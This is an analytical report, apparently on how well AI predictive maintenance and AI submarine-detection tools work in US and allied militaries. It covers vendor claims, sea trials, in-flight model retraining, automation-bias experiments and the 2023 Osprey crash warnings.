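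In DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record*, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Lasher of the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which runs PANDA, credited the software with "a complete elimination of unscheduled breaks" and a 51% cut in unscheduled maintenance hours on the B-1 systems concerned. If 49% of those hours remained, crews were still doing considerable unplanned work, so the first claim probably covers a narrower set of faults than it suggests. Lasher gave no number of aircraft and no comparison group. The Air Force also cites more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, but this figure measures the software's output and gives little indication of how often mechanics acted on them or found a fault.

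C3 AI's main figure is 92% "accuracy of alerts scored". This probably means that reviewers judged 92% of the alerts they scored to be correct, which would make it a measure of precision. The company does not say how many alerts went unscored. If reviewers scored 100 of 300 alerts and found 92 correct, but only half of the other 200 were correct, the overall precision would be 64%. The figure also leaves out failures that triggered no alert.

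The F-35's health-monitoring system did far worse on a stricter count, with 33 false alarms for every valid event, so only about 3% of its alarms were correct. The Pentagon's testing office published that ratio, while the 92% figure comes from a company that sells software. The figures cannot be used to rank the two systems because the systems do different jobs, and the F-35's mostly reported faults that had already occurred. GAO left the F-35 out of its 2022 review because it reports on that aircraft separately.

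### What PANDA costs and who decides

In May 2025, C3 AI (2025) announced that the Air Force had raised the ceiling of the company's contract from $100 million to $450 million, to run until October 2029. The company had used up the first $100 million. The ceiling is the most the Air Force may order, and the first order after the increase was for $13 million. In the same announcement, the company estimated that aircraft availability across the Air Force could rise by "up to 25%", but no published test supports that estimate.

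The B-1 savings reported to GAO come to $250,000 per bomber per year. As a rough estimate, the Air Force would recover $100 million at that rate after 400 aircraft-years, such as 100 aircraft for four years. C3 AI says that PANDA monitors hundreds of aircraft, so the software could pay for itself if other types save as much as the B-1. They may save less, because the B-1 has unusually many sensors and most of its reported savings came before PANDA's sensor models reached it in late 2022.

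People decide whether to act on PANDA's recommendations. Engineers responsible for an aircraft type and maintenance managers at the major commands check its sensor alerts. C3 AI's *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI* adds that maintainers validate the recommendations and that supply analysts use the forecasts to plan stocks of parts.

The quality of the human check depends partly on how much time users have for each recommendation. C3 AI counted about 775 active users in 2023. If they had shared 30,000 recommendations equally, each would have had nearly 40 to examine. Neither organisation gives the period in which the software produced them, so the time available for each is unknown.

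### Correct forecasts that nobody acts on

A forecast prevents a failure only if the unit can get the replacement part, and often it can't. The Air Force chose KC-135 components for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough spares for them. GAO found that those spares had run out after three years. A shortage of parts also limited predictive maintenance on the B-1.

Supply rules made this worse. A unit normally has to hand in a broken part before it receives a new one, so it cannot replace a part that is only predicted to fail. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their pilot projects. The Rapid Sustainment Office, which produced the forecasts, could buy some things for predictive maintenance but had no authority to increase the supply of spares, so it could not ensure that units were able to use the forecasts.

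Data can also fail to arrive in time. Army crews use portable computers to carry readings from vehicles and aircraft, but they did not have enough of them. Some aircraft sensors depend on obsolete memory cards. The Navy increased its ship sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, which gives it 3,600 times as many readings to store or send ashore over a limited connection.

Some of the data are wrong when they are recorded. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements. If pilots log 2 hours for every 1.8-hour flight, a part due for replacement after 500 logged hours has flown only 450. Maintainers then replace it early, and a model trained on those records overestimates how many actual hours the part lasts. The Army hopes sensors will provide the actual flight hours.

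Maintainers also have little time to spare. The four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintenance personnel in 2021 than in 2007, while the equipment had grown older and more complex. At one base, maintainers said that recording predictive work separately took time from more urgent jobs, but nobody can evaluate the forecasts without those records.

The services set staff numbers partly by maintenance hours, so a unit that saves 6,100 hours risks losing people. The Army exempted the unit in Hawaii from cuts, and its mechanics spent the saved time on other work. GAO's interviewees acknowledged that such temporary exemptions were not a permanent solution. Until the services change the rule, a maintenance chief might reasonably prefer to keep the old schedule.

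The forecasts themselves are also in doubt. In the first trial aboard the USS Mason, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected them and coached the crew, who acted on the alerts more often in a second trial. The Navy made both changes at once, so the trial can't show how much the coaching contributed. This matters because coaching alone might lead a crew to follow bad alerts as readily as good ones. Experiments on how people use machine warnings separate these effects better.

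The crew's doubts on the first trial were justified. Mechanics' scepticism protects a programme from bad forecasts but gets in the way of good ones. A programme office can tell how good its forecasts are only by recording what happened after mechanics ignored alerts. If 10 of 50 ignored alerts preceded a failure and parts without alerts rarely failed, the crew should have heeded the alerts more often.

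### New contracts in 2025 and 2026

The services have kept buying these tools, and the newer contracts cover more of the steps between forecasting a failure and repairing the aircraft. Airforce Technology reported that StandardAero won an Air Force award in October 2026 to apply its Maintenance Insight software to the F100-220 engine, which powers more than 175 F-15 fighters. The software uses reliability models of the ways an engine can fail, and its forecasts help propulsion managers decide how much work to do on an engine and which engines to send on a deployment. It already covered four other engine types, including the J85 in the T-38 training jet.

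Forecasts for the J85 will be of little use without spare parts. ExecutiveBiz's *GE Aerospace Secures DLA Contract for J85 Engine Readiness* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for the services, hired GE Aerospace under a separate contract in February 2026 to forecast demand for J85 parts and spot shortages early. The contract runs for seven months, with an option for almost four and a half more years. This work addresses what happened with the KC-135 more directly than a better failure model would.

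The Marine Corps has bought tools for other decisions. Virtualitics (2025) announced a contract to forecast the readiness of squadrons that fly the MV-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. In July 2026, Tagup announced a contract with a maintenance battalion in California. When an engine or transmission fails, Tagup's software will recommend whether to repair it in the battalion, send it to a contractor or return it to a depot. The Marines will make the choice. An error would waste money and add weeks of waiting, but would not directly endanger anyone.

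The software company Air (2026) announced a partnership with Fathom5, and the two companies say Fathom5's condition-based maintenance AI is already deployed on a US Navy warship. The announcement cites a 99.6% cut in the time needed to identify replacement parts, but that figure comes from Air's earlier work and does not measure how well Fathom5's software predicts failures. None of the companies' announcements from 2025 and 2026 gives a false alarm rate or the share of failures missed.

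The Marine Corps also chose SteerBridge Strategies in October 2026 to develop forecasting tools for its aircraft and helicopters, according to Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, a Greek news report. The Marine Corps had not announced the cost, final terms or timetable. Developers have considered data from F-35 fighters and KC-130J tankers, and a trial is planned at one of the Marine Corps' Arizona bases. The tools are meant to support technicians and inspectors, who would keep their current roles.

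In April 2026, Lieutenant General William Swan said that such tools become useful in operations at an accuracy of nearly 90%. That is a target, and nobody has reported that SteerBridge's software meets it. "Accuracy" also needs to be defined before the trial begins. If it means that 90% of alerts are correct, the target is demanding, and mechanics would have good reason to act on the alerts. If it means that 90% of all judgements are correct, software that never raised an alert could pass, because so few parts are failing at any one time.

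## Sea trials of AI for detecting submarines

Public information about AI in submarine hunting comes mostly from ministers, officers and manufacturers, whereas US auditors have inspected maintenance records and published their findings. An exercise at sea is a good chance to test submarine-hunting software because the organisers know where the target is, so they can count detections and false alarms. Governments and companies announced several trials between 2023 and 2026, but the announcements give no detection or false alarm rates.

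### The AUKUS algorithms on patrol aircraft

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States develop military technology together under the AUKUS pact. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023), the three countries had demonstrated common AI algorithms that process data from each other's sonobuoys, and would deploy the algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft. Two weeks later Dstl (2023), the British government's defence laboratory, reported that UK algorithms had processed data aboard US patrol aircraft for the first time.

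The Australian Naval Institute explains that sharing sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even among close allies, because the data reveal what a country can hear, where it has dropped its buoys and what it is tracking. Sharing may also be technically difficult. Tyagi's model of merchant ships had partly learned to recognise the recording equipment, and an algorithm trained mostly on data from American buoys might do the same, which could cause problems when it receives sound from British ones. The partners have not said whether they tested for this.

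Commander Leigh Jackson, who directs the Australian Navy's AI team, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the algorithm processes signals from buoys when there are too many for a person to handle in real time. A P-8A drops the buoys to listen for ships, submarines, whales or anything unknown.

In March 2025 the partners tested new versions of the algorithms against each other during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. That July, the software flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, during Talisman Sabre, a multinational exercise in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) describes the software as a digital assistant that analysed data during the flight and passed the results to the crew. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the air force officer responsible for its proper use, said that "AI is a helper, not a decider" and that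 the operators were always in control.

Conroy's description fits software that recommends, but Jackson's suggests that it also filters. If an aircraft is monitoring 32 sonobuoys and its operators can examine eight at a time, something has to determine which of the other 24 they should examine. If the software does this, it may dismiss a submarine's signal from a buoy that no operator is watching.

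The only published result is a claim by Captain Adam Allica, who leads the project's military side in Australia, that the models let crews locate and identify adversaries more quickly than human operators could alone. The Australian Department of Defence repeats this claim in a later summary of AUKUS work. Neither account gives the time saved, the number of targets or the software's error rate. The claim means little without the error rate, because a program could detect submarines sooner simply by raising more false alarms.

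British aircraft were not yet carrying the algorithms in June 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, had said only that the partners had developed them for use on P-8 aircraft. A follow-up question asked whether any Royal Air Force P-8 had carried AI to date. Pollard (2026), the responsible minister, replied in *Boeing P-8* that the ministry planned to fly the algorithms on its aircraft "in the future" and that Britain was benefiting from data and lessons from its partners' use of them. He did not say explicitly that none had, but a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force states that British P-8s did not yet have the software.

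Two and a half years after ministers announced the deployment, the country that had supplied some of the first algorithms was not using them on its aircraft. Pollard gave no reason. The delay could be due to safety certification, a lack of money or doubts about performance, and only the last would be evidence about how well the software detects submarines.

### SensorMAX on helicopters

The defence company Lockheed Martin has released more detail about a second system, its SensorMAX software. In July 2026, two US Navy MH-60R helicopters carried the software at Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the helicopters dropped sonobuoys and the software monitored the sound, helping crews to identify targets. A crew could manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with older equipment.

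Doubling the number of feeds also doubles the number of sounds that could be misjudged. At the false alarm rate in the earlier sonobuoy example, 0.1% for every 10 seconds of sound, a crew would get about six false alerts in a four-hour flight with four feeds and about 12 with eight. SensorMAX's actual rate could be much lower or much higher.

When the software could not classify a sound, operators sent it to a ground station, according to New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026*. People there labelled the sound, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin says each retraining took less than five minutes.

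Retraining was much slower two years earlier. Laird (2026) interviewed two of the developers, Rob Ziemba and Chip Whitfield, in *Putting the Artisan's Brain in a Box*. At an exercise in 2024, the helicopter had to land so that someone could carry its data by hand to a secure room and bring back the retrained model. The team got this down to 37 minutes with the rotors still turning. It later moved the data onto a network, found in May 2026 that the connection was inadequate, and rewrote the software for it overnight between two flights. At RIMPAC, the team retrained the model two or three times in each four-hour flight, or about once every 80 to 120 minutes. The five-minute figure therefore covers only part of the time between hearing a new sound and having a model that recognises it.

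Whitfield told Laird that the project began because expert sonar operators were retiring. The Navy had spent two decades concentrating on the Middle East, where submarines were not the main threat, and had become less skilled at interpreting underwater sound. The team wanted to preserve the knowledge of people like Chris Moon, an instructor who had trained helicopter sonar operators for forty years. But retraining the software in flight requires someone who can identify new sounds. If the experts retire and the software takes over the routine listening, fewer people may be able to label those sounds correctly.

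Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* contains the only published figure on detection. Whitfield told Fabey that in a first trial before RIMPAC, against a standard training target, the software shortened the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes, when the team had expected about five. A submarine travelling at eight knots covers one nautical mile in that time. If a crew would otherwise have detected the submarine 30 minutes after its position was last known, detecting it seven and a half minutes sooner would shrink the area where it could be from about 50 square nautical miles to 28.

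That would be a valuable gain, but Whitfield didn't say how many runs there were or how long a crew took without the software. In a single run, a crew could save several minutes because it happened to drop a buoy in the right place. A lower alert threshold would also bring earlier detections, but with more false alarms. A training target may be easier to recognise than a submarine if it makes the same sounds on every run.

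At RIMPAC, the team tried the software on what Whitfield called "the real thing". The only result he gave was that initial identification went better than expected. He considers SensorMAX ready for real operations. Navy officials would not discuss their immediate plans with Fabey.

The exercise may also have been a poor test of reliability because the software kept changing. Ziemba described engineers who travelled with the aircrew and rewrote the operators' screens overnight after a single flight. This is a sensible way to improve a prototype, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the team retrained the model two or three times on each of ten flights, a detection rate for the whole exercise would combine results from 20 to 30 models and would be a weak measure of the final model's performance.

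### A model that changes during a flight

There are good reasons to retrain a model at sea. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* notes that a vessel's sound varies with ocean conditions and sensor performance. Spadon and colleagues found that their models did about five percentage points worse at hydrophone stations new to them, a loss that a model cannot recover without being updated. Retraining in the field also predates SensorMAX. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that models were retrained in flight during an AUKUS trial in Wiltshire in April 2023, which did not involve submarines.

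The most obvious danger is a wrong label. Suppose a fishing boat passes near a submarine and an operator labels five minutes of the boat's engine noise as the submarine. At one example every 10 seconds, the model gets 30 wrong examples from each buoy that heard the boat. The update then goes to both helicopters. When the second crew's software also classifies the boat as a submarine, its alert looks like independent confirmation, although both alerts come from one operator's mistake. The exercise staff at RIMPAC could have corrected such a label because they knew where the target was, but in a real hunt the crews might never discover the error.

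The AUKUS partners are also developing a toolbox for quickly training, retraining and sharing models. Sharing models could give all three countries the benefit of accurate labels in the training data, but it would spread the effects of labelling errors just as easily.

Training a model on a new sound can make it worse at recognising old sounds, even when the new sound is labelled correctly, because the training changes numbers inside the model that it also uses for the old ones. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix stored examples of the old sounds into the new training data.

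Lockheed Martin's product page *SensorMAX* describes classifiers smaller than a megabyte that are built on a larger, general model for interpreting signals and that users can retrain on consumer graphics cards. This suggests that an update replaces only the small classifier and leaves the larger model unchanged, which would limit how much the system forgets from earlier training.

Even so, adding a class can affect the others. In the earlier softmax example, a sound with raw numbers of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 for five classes got a score of 59% for the first. Suppose that class is a known type of submarine, and an update adds a class for a fishing boat that also gets a raw number of 2 on this sound. The scores must add up to 100%, so the submarine's score drops to 37%. If the alert threshold is 50%, the crew no longer gets an alert for a submarine that the software recognised before the update.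 More training should separate the two classes, but a few minutes of sound from one boat may not be enough.

Testing could catch many of these errors. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. At 10 seconds each, that is more than eight hours of sound. A computer can process recordings much faster than they play, so a check against a library of old sounds might take only minutes. This check would be worth running before every update, in addition to any formal retest the rules require.

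Testing an update on the new sound is harder because all the recordings of it come from one encounter. Training on some seconds of that encounter and testing on others causes the same data leakage that inflated results on public collections of ship noise. The first fair test is the next encounter, when the crew may already be relying on the update. Lockheed Martin describes its process as capture, label, retrain and deploy, which doesn't include a testing step. The company does say it tracks the source of all its training data, which would help an investigator trace a bad label afterwards.

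A crew could reduce the risk by running the old model alongside the new one. If only one of them classifies a contact as a submarine, the operator would know to examine the sound. Running both would double the computing work, which seems manageable with such small classifiers.

Maintenance engineers rarely need to take this risk. They can test a new model on several months of recorded flights before mechanics act on its alerts, and a pump with 200 hours left can still be inspected when they finish.

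### Searching without a crew

The SensorMAX team also tried to use sound from the Wave Glider, a small uncrewed surface vessel. The vessel carried a type of listening array that the helicopter's software was not built for, and the team wanted to update the helicopter's model with data from the array. Administrative restrictions prevented the team from demonstrating this at RIMPAC. Whitfield told Laird that system checks and data from an earlier exercise had convinced him that the update would work, but this is weaker evidence than a completed trial.

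Some sensors work with no crew nearby. The US Navy's Lanternfish exercise in the summer of 2026 brought together about 50 technologies from 26 companies, according to Navy Leaders' *Ultra Maritime Showcases Counter-UUV Tech To AUKUS Allies* (2026). One was Seabed Sentry, a cable-free tube about 2.4 metres long made by the defence company Anduril. It is designed to lie on the seabed for months or years, and in the exercise it carried Sea Spear, a passive sonar from Ultra Maritime.

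Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) gives Anduril's account of the exercise. When an underwater drone moved through a channel, the sonar detected, classified and tracked it. Seabed Sentry sent the track to Anduril's command software, which forwarded it to the Navy's own system. Seconds later, an operator saw the drone on a screen and could decide how to respond. Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system" because nobody had to relay the information by hand, and every decision up to the alert was therefore automated.

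The node analyses the sound itself and sends only a short message with what it heard and where the contact is going, partly for physical reasons. Radio does not travel far under water, and OKDiario's *Ni barcos ni radares* (2026) explains that communication by sound is too slow to send whole recordings. If a hydrophone takes 20,000 16-bit measurements a second and an acoustic link carries 1,000 bits a second, one minute of sound would take more than five hours to send. A 400-bit message with the contact's type, direction and speed would take less than half a second.

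The operator therefore has little to check the message against. A sonar operator on an aircraft who doubts an alert can listen to the buoy. With a seabed node, the operator gets only the word "drone" and a track, and if the node misses a drone, the screen looks the same as it would if the channel were empty. If the node stored its recordings, analysts could look for misses after a crew recovered it, perhaps months later. The node could also include the main tones in each message. Five frequencies at 16 bits each would add only 80 bits, and an analyst could use them to question the machine's label.

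Ultra Maritime (2026) says that its sonar "consistently" detected, tracked and classified medium and large underwater drones, which could mean 9 passes out of 10 or 99 out of 100. The company does not mention small drones, which OKDiario points out are the cheapest and the most worrying for a port. Ultra Maritime presents the result as progress in anti-submarine warfare, although the targets were not submarines.

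Passive sonar often cannot give a target's distance, so Ultra Maritime (2026) also combined Sea Spear with an active sonobuoy at the same exercise. The passive array detected the drones, and the buoy's pulses located them. The company does not say whether a person or the software ordered the pulses. The choice matters because a pulse warns the target, and a ship's crew would think carefully before sending one.

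Anduril argues that harbours need defences that respond "at machine speed" instead of ones built around people. Lanternfish did not test responding at machine speed, because an operator received the alert and chose the response.

Vehicles that can move may also have to decide where to go after detecting a submarine. Breaking Defense reports that the Remus 600 series of underwater drones manages at most five knots, compared with more than 25 for a US nuclear-powered attack submarine. The drones spread out and wait until their algorithms flag something, then report to people. Suppose a drone can report only when it surfaces, every six hours. If it detects a submarine just after diving, it has to decide alone whether to stay, follow or surface early. If it waits for its next scheduled report, a submarine travelling at eight knots could be 48 nautical miles away.

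Better communication would return some of these decisions to people. Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability* suggests that cheap uncrewed surface vessels could relay messages to and from underwater drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that the AUKUS partners and Japan had jointly tested communication with underwater autonomous systems at Exercise Talisman Sabre. It did not publish how many messages got through or over what distance.

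A later exercise, held in San Diego in October 2026, included an anti-submarine warfare component. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* lists Britain's contribution as 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two targets. It gives no results, but the ministry plans to make a new sensor available to all three countries from 2027. Uncrewed underwater vehicles would deploy the sensor to detect and classify underwater threats.

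### A Chinese claim

China is also applying AI to submarine detection, but the public evidence is limited. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that Chinese media claimed in 2025 that researchers had developed AI that combines sonobuoy data with other information, such as water temperature and salinity. The design is plausible, since water data also seemed to help the ship classifier that Elsborg and colleagues tested.

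Peck does not say whether the Chinese researchers tested their system in simulation or at sea, and he gives no detection or false alarm rate. In a simulation, researchers choose how the submarine behaves and how the water carries its sound, so a high score may show only that the software suits their assumptions. At sea, the submarine's captain can do something they did not expect. Without knowing which test was used, readers can treat the claim only as a description of a design. The AUKUS announcements at least show that the software was used in flight, but they are no more help in estimating how often it is right.

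### Why outsiders cannot tell success from failure

The table lists what the announcements do contain. None of them includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

| Trial or claim | Target | Published result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS algorithms on an Australian P-8A, July 2025 | Not given | Quicker than operators alone | Australian Department of Defence |
| SensorMAX before RIMPAC | Standard training target | Initial detection phase shorter by 7.5 minutes | Lockheed Martin engineer |
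| SensorMAX at RIMPAC, July 2026 | "The real thing" | Eight feeds; retraining in under five minutes | Lockheed Martin |
| Sea Spear and Seabed Sentry, summer 2026 | Medium and large underwater drones | "Consistently" detected | Anduril and Ultra Maritime |
| AUKUS uncrewed vessels, October 2026 | Two anti-submarine targets | None | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Chinese system, 2025 | Not given | None in Peck's report | Chinese media |

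Navies have a reason to keep detection rates secret. If a submarine captain knew that a P-8A crew detected a certain class of submarine 80% of the time at 5 kilometres but only 10% at 15, he or she would know how far away to stay. The AUKUS partners acknowledged in their joint statement of December 2023 that many AUKUS activities remained classified.

But manufacturers could make the same announcements about very different systems. Suppose a submarine passes two aircraft ten times each. The software on one aircraft detects nine passes and raises five false alarms, while the software on the other detects four passes and raises 200 false alarms. If each system detected a few passes before its crew did, both manufacturers could truthfully announce that their AI had found submarines faster than human operators. A company can also choose which trials to announce, so a reader may see only the one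 good result out of several.

Even full results from one exercise would leave the detection rate very uncertain. If a system detected a submarine on nine of ten passes, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

A navy's purchases don't reliably show how well detection software performed in trials. Ziemba complained to Laird that the Navy had sent SensorMAX, which he considers proven, through the ordinary years-long budget process. Whitfield blames bureaucracy and may be right, but a navy with private doubts about the software's false alarms could do the same.

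Even the navies that keep their results secret may not know how well the software detects submarines on real patrols. In an exercise, they can compare every alert with the target's recorded position. On a real patrol, they usually have no record of a submarine that the software misses, whereas they eventually discover a missed pump fault when the pump breaks.

Some figures would reveal less than others. The Pentagon's testing office published how often the F-35's health-monitoring system raised false alarms, even though much about the aircraft is secret. A navy could similarly publish how many false alarms per flight hour its software raised on merchant ships and whales, without disclosing the distance at which the software detects submarines. The navy could also say whether anyone other than the manufacturer counted the errors.

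## Experiments and accident reports on how people use machine warnings

Armed forces that adopt detection software usually rely on a person to catch its errors. That person may accept the software's advice without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. People can also ignore good advice, often after too many false alarms. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to follow software's advice.

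Automation bias can make an operator act on a wrong alert, such as one that labels a whale a submarine. It can also make an operator fail to act because the software raised no alert. The second error is more likely when software filters what people see, and it's harder to study because the operator leaves no decision to examine.

Ignoring alerts can seem sensible to a mechanic when most of them are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 parts, a mechanic who ignored all 59 alerts would be right 50 times but would leave nine failing parts in service.

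### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

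After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer was final. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

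People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of a change varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of factual knowledge, familiarity from news and friends, and experience of programming or using AI. They estimated that people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

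The estimate for people with the most background is the least certain because only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, people got 53% of the aircraft right on average, and guessing would have given about 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

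A better measure is how often changes prompted by AI advice corrected an error. About half did among people who did badly in practice and had little background in AI, which is roughly what blind acceptance would produce, because the advice was right at random. The share rose to nearly 70% for those with the most background, so knowing more about AI may help people choose which advice to follow.

### The same task at West Point

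In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave this task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the visible features were enough to check the answer.

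Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the young public did so in 9.0%. Both figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

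Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92% of errors. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the cadet had nothing to change, and the round did not count as automation bias. Judging by the number of rounds, the analysis seems to have included those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. The 702 members of the public had ten rounds each, about 45% of them with AI advice, and half of those were easy. That makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the published comparison.

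The same problem affects the results on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds in both groups, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But cadets who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept their answer would apparently be counted as rejecting correct advice. Since only about half of the advice was correct, the cadet may have been right to keep the answer in most of those rounds.

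The difference in automation bias between the groups is more convincing. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably started with more right answers that bad advice could change, yet they switched to wrong answers less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and public experience of AI grew considerably in between. In addition, the cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

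### Sonar operators and maintainers

*Trust, Interruption, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control*, which is closer to naval work, reports a 95-person study of alerts and image classification for operators who control several underwater vehicles. Trust in reliable alerts helped participants stay focused but had little effect on how fast they responded. Interruptions that made them switch tasks reduced their performance at first, though it improved over time. They classified images more accurately in silence, and alerts in a female voice distracted them. An audible alert may therefore draw an operator's attention to one contact while making them worse at judging another.

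The study also compared people with a machine-learning classifier, whose predictions aligned with faster and more accurate human responses. This could mean that the same images were easy for both. The comparison doesn't establish whether an operator would notice when the classifier was wrong.

*Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties* describes a simulator that novices can learn quickly. They watch for several sound sources at once and sort them into categories, while researchers vary the strength and number of the signals. Researchers could also use it to test automation bias by adding software that sometimes gives the wrong category, and they would know the right answer for every signal.

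Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, used expert operators and real sonar images from mine-hunting exercises off the Belgian coast. She mapped how hard it was to recognise threats in each area of seabed and used the map to divide the images. A navy could use such a map to send people the images that software handles worst. The approach would be harder to apply to submarines, because their sound may fade within minutes, while a mine stays in place as an operator studies the image.

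Other researchers are still working out how to run these experiments. In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth propose a game for studying sonar operators who work with AI, and call distrust of AI a major obstacle. In *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, Wong, Bennett and colleagues (2025) argue that designing scenarios carefully makes the results more useful. They work for the US Navy and say that Navy-specific results are still to come.

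For maintainers, the closest evidence comes from the USS Mason, where the Navy corrected faulty algorithms and coached the crew at the same time. An experiment could separate the effects of the two changes without risking any equipment. Researchers could give 40 mechanics the same 50 sensor histories from parts whose condition a depot later confirmed. Half the mechanics would receive coaching, and all of them would see correct alerts on some histories and wrong alerts on others. If coaching made mechanics act more often on both correct and wrong alerts, it would have made them more likely to follow alerts without improving their judgement.

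### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments on volunteers are good at isolating causes. If researchers randomly assign people to different displays and one group accepts more bad advice, the display is probably the reason. But the rate at which volunteers accept bad advice is a much weaker guide to what a sonar crew would do.

Experiments on how people respond to software errors are difficult partly because good software makes few of them. If a classifier is wrong once in 100 cases, only about one volunteer in ten would see an error in ten rounds. Researchers therefore add errors, but frequent errors may make people more watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen months of correct labels might check less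 carefully than a volunteer who has just seen several wrong ones.

Errors in the aircraft experiment were also unusually easy to catch, because Horowitz and Kahn assigned wrong advice at random. Real software tends to fail on difficult sounds, which may confuse the operator too. Suppose the software and the operator each misjudge 10% of contacts. The operator will catch nine in ten of the software's errors if their errors are independent, but none if they misjudge the same contacts.

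Unlike volunteers, trained crews know what normal equipment sounds like, can ask a colleague, and may have seen the software fail before, but they also face fatigue, rank and the pressure of a mission. Cadets share some of the training but little of this experience, and their survey took a median of 12 minutes. Accident reports show how crews behave under these pressures, although each describes only one event and investigators write it knowing how it ended.

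### Gearbox warnings before the 2023 Osprey crash

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. The Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes 49 minutes of warnings about the left gearbox, which carried power from the engine to the rotor.

These warnings did not use machine learning. Each gearbox had three magnetic detectors that caught bits of metal in the oil. When metal bridged a detector's contacts, the system sent an electric current through the metal to burn it off. If this worked, the words "chip burn" appeared on a screen without a sound and disappeared when a crew member acknowledged them. If three attempts failed, a "chips" caution appeared with an audible tone.

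| Local time | Warning | What the procedures required | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | First chip burn | No landing | Acknowledged it |
| 13:51 | Second chip burn | No landing | Reviewed the checklist and continued |
| 14:03 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Continued the mission |
| 14:09 | Fourth chip burn | No change | Continued the mission |
| 14:18 | Fifth chip burn | No change | Continued the mission |
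| 14:21 | Chips caution | Land as soon as possible | Turned towards Yakushima |
| 14:36 | Chip detector failure | Chips caution still in force | Continued preparing to land |
| 14:39 | Low oil pressure, then driveshaft failure | Too late to act | Lost control within seconds |

"Land as soon as practical" meant that a long flight was not recommended, but the pilot could choose where to land and how long to fly. "Land as soon as possible" meant landing at the nearest safe site, although the pilot had some discretion when flying over water. The crew therefore broke no explicit landing rule by continuing after the third chip burn.

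The crew had better places to land. At the third chip burn, Kanoya Air Base was about 10 miles behind them, but they did not discuss it and talked instead about Okinawa, about 300 nautical miles away over open water. After the chips caution, they headed for Yakushima, about 11 minutes away, although they could have landed sooner on two other islands.

The pilot was also commanding the other aircraft in the exercise. The crew had dealt with three restarts of the mission computer that day and were trying to fix an intelligence receiver when several of the warnings appeared. Only two of the crew said they had seen a chip burn in flight before.

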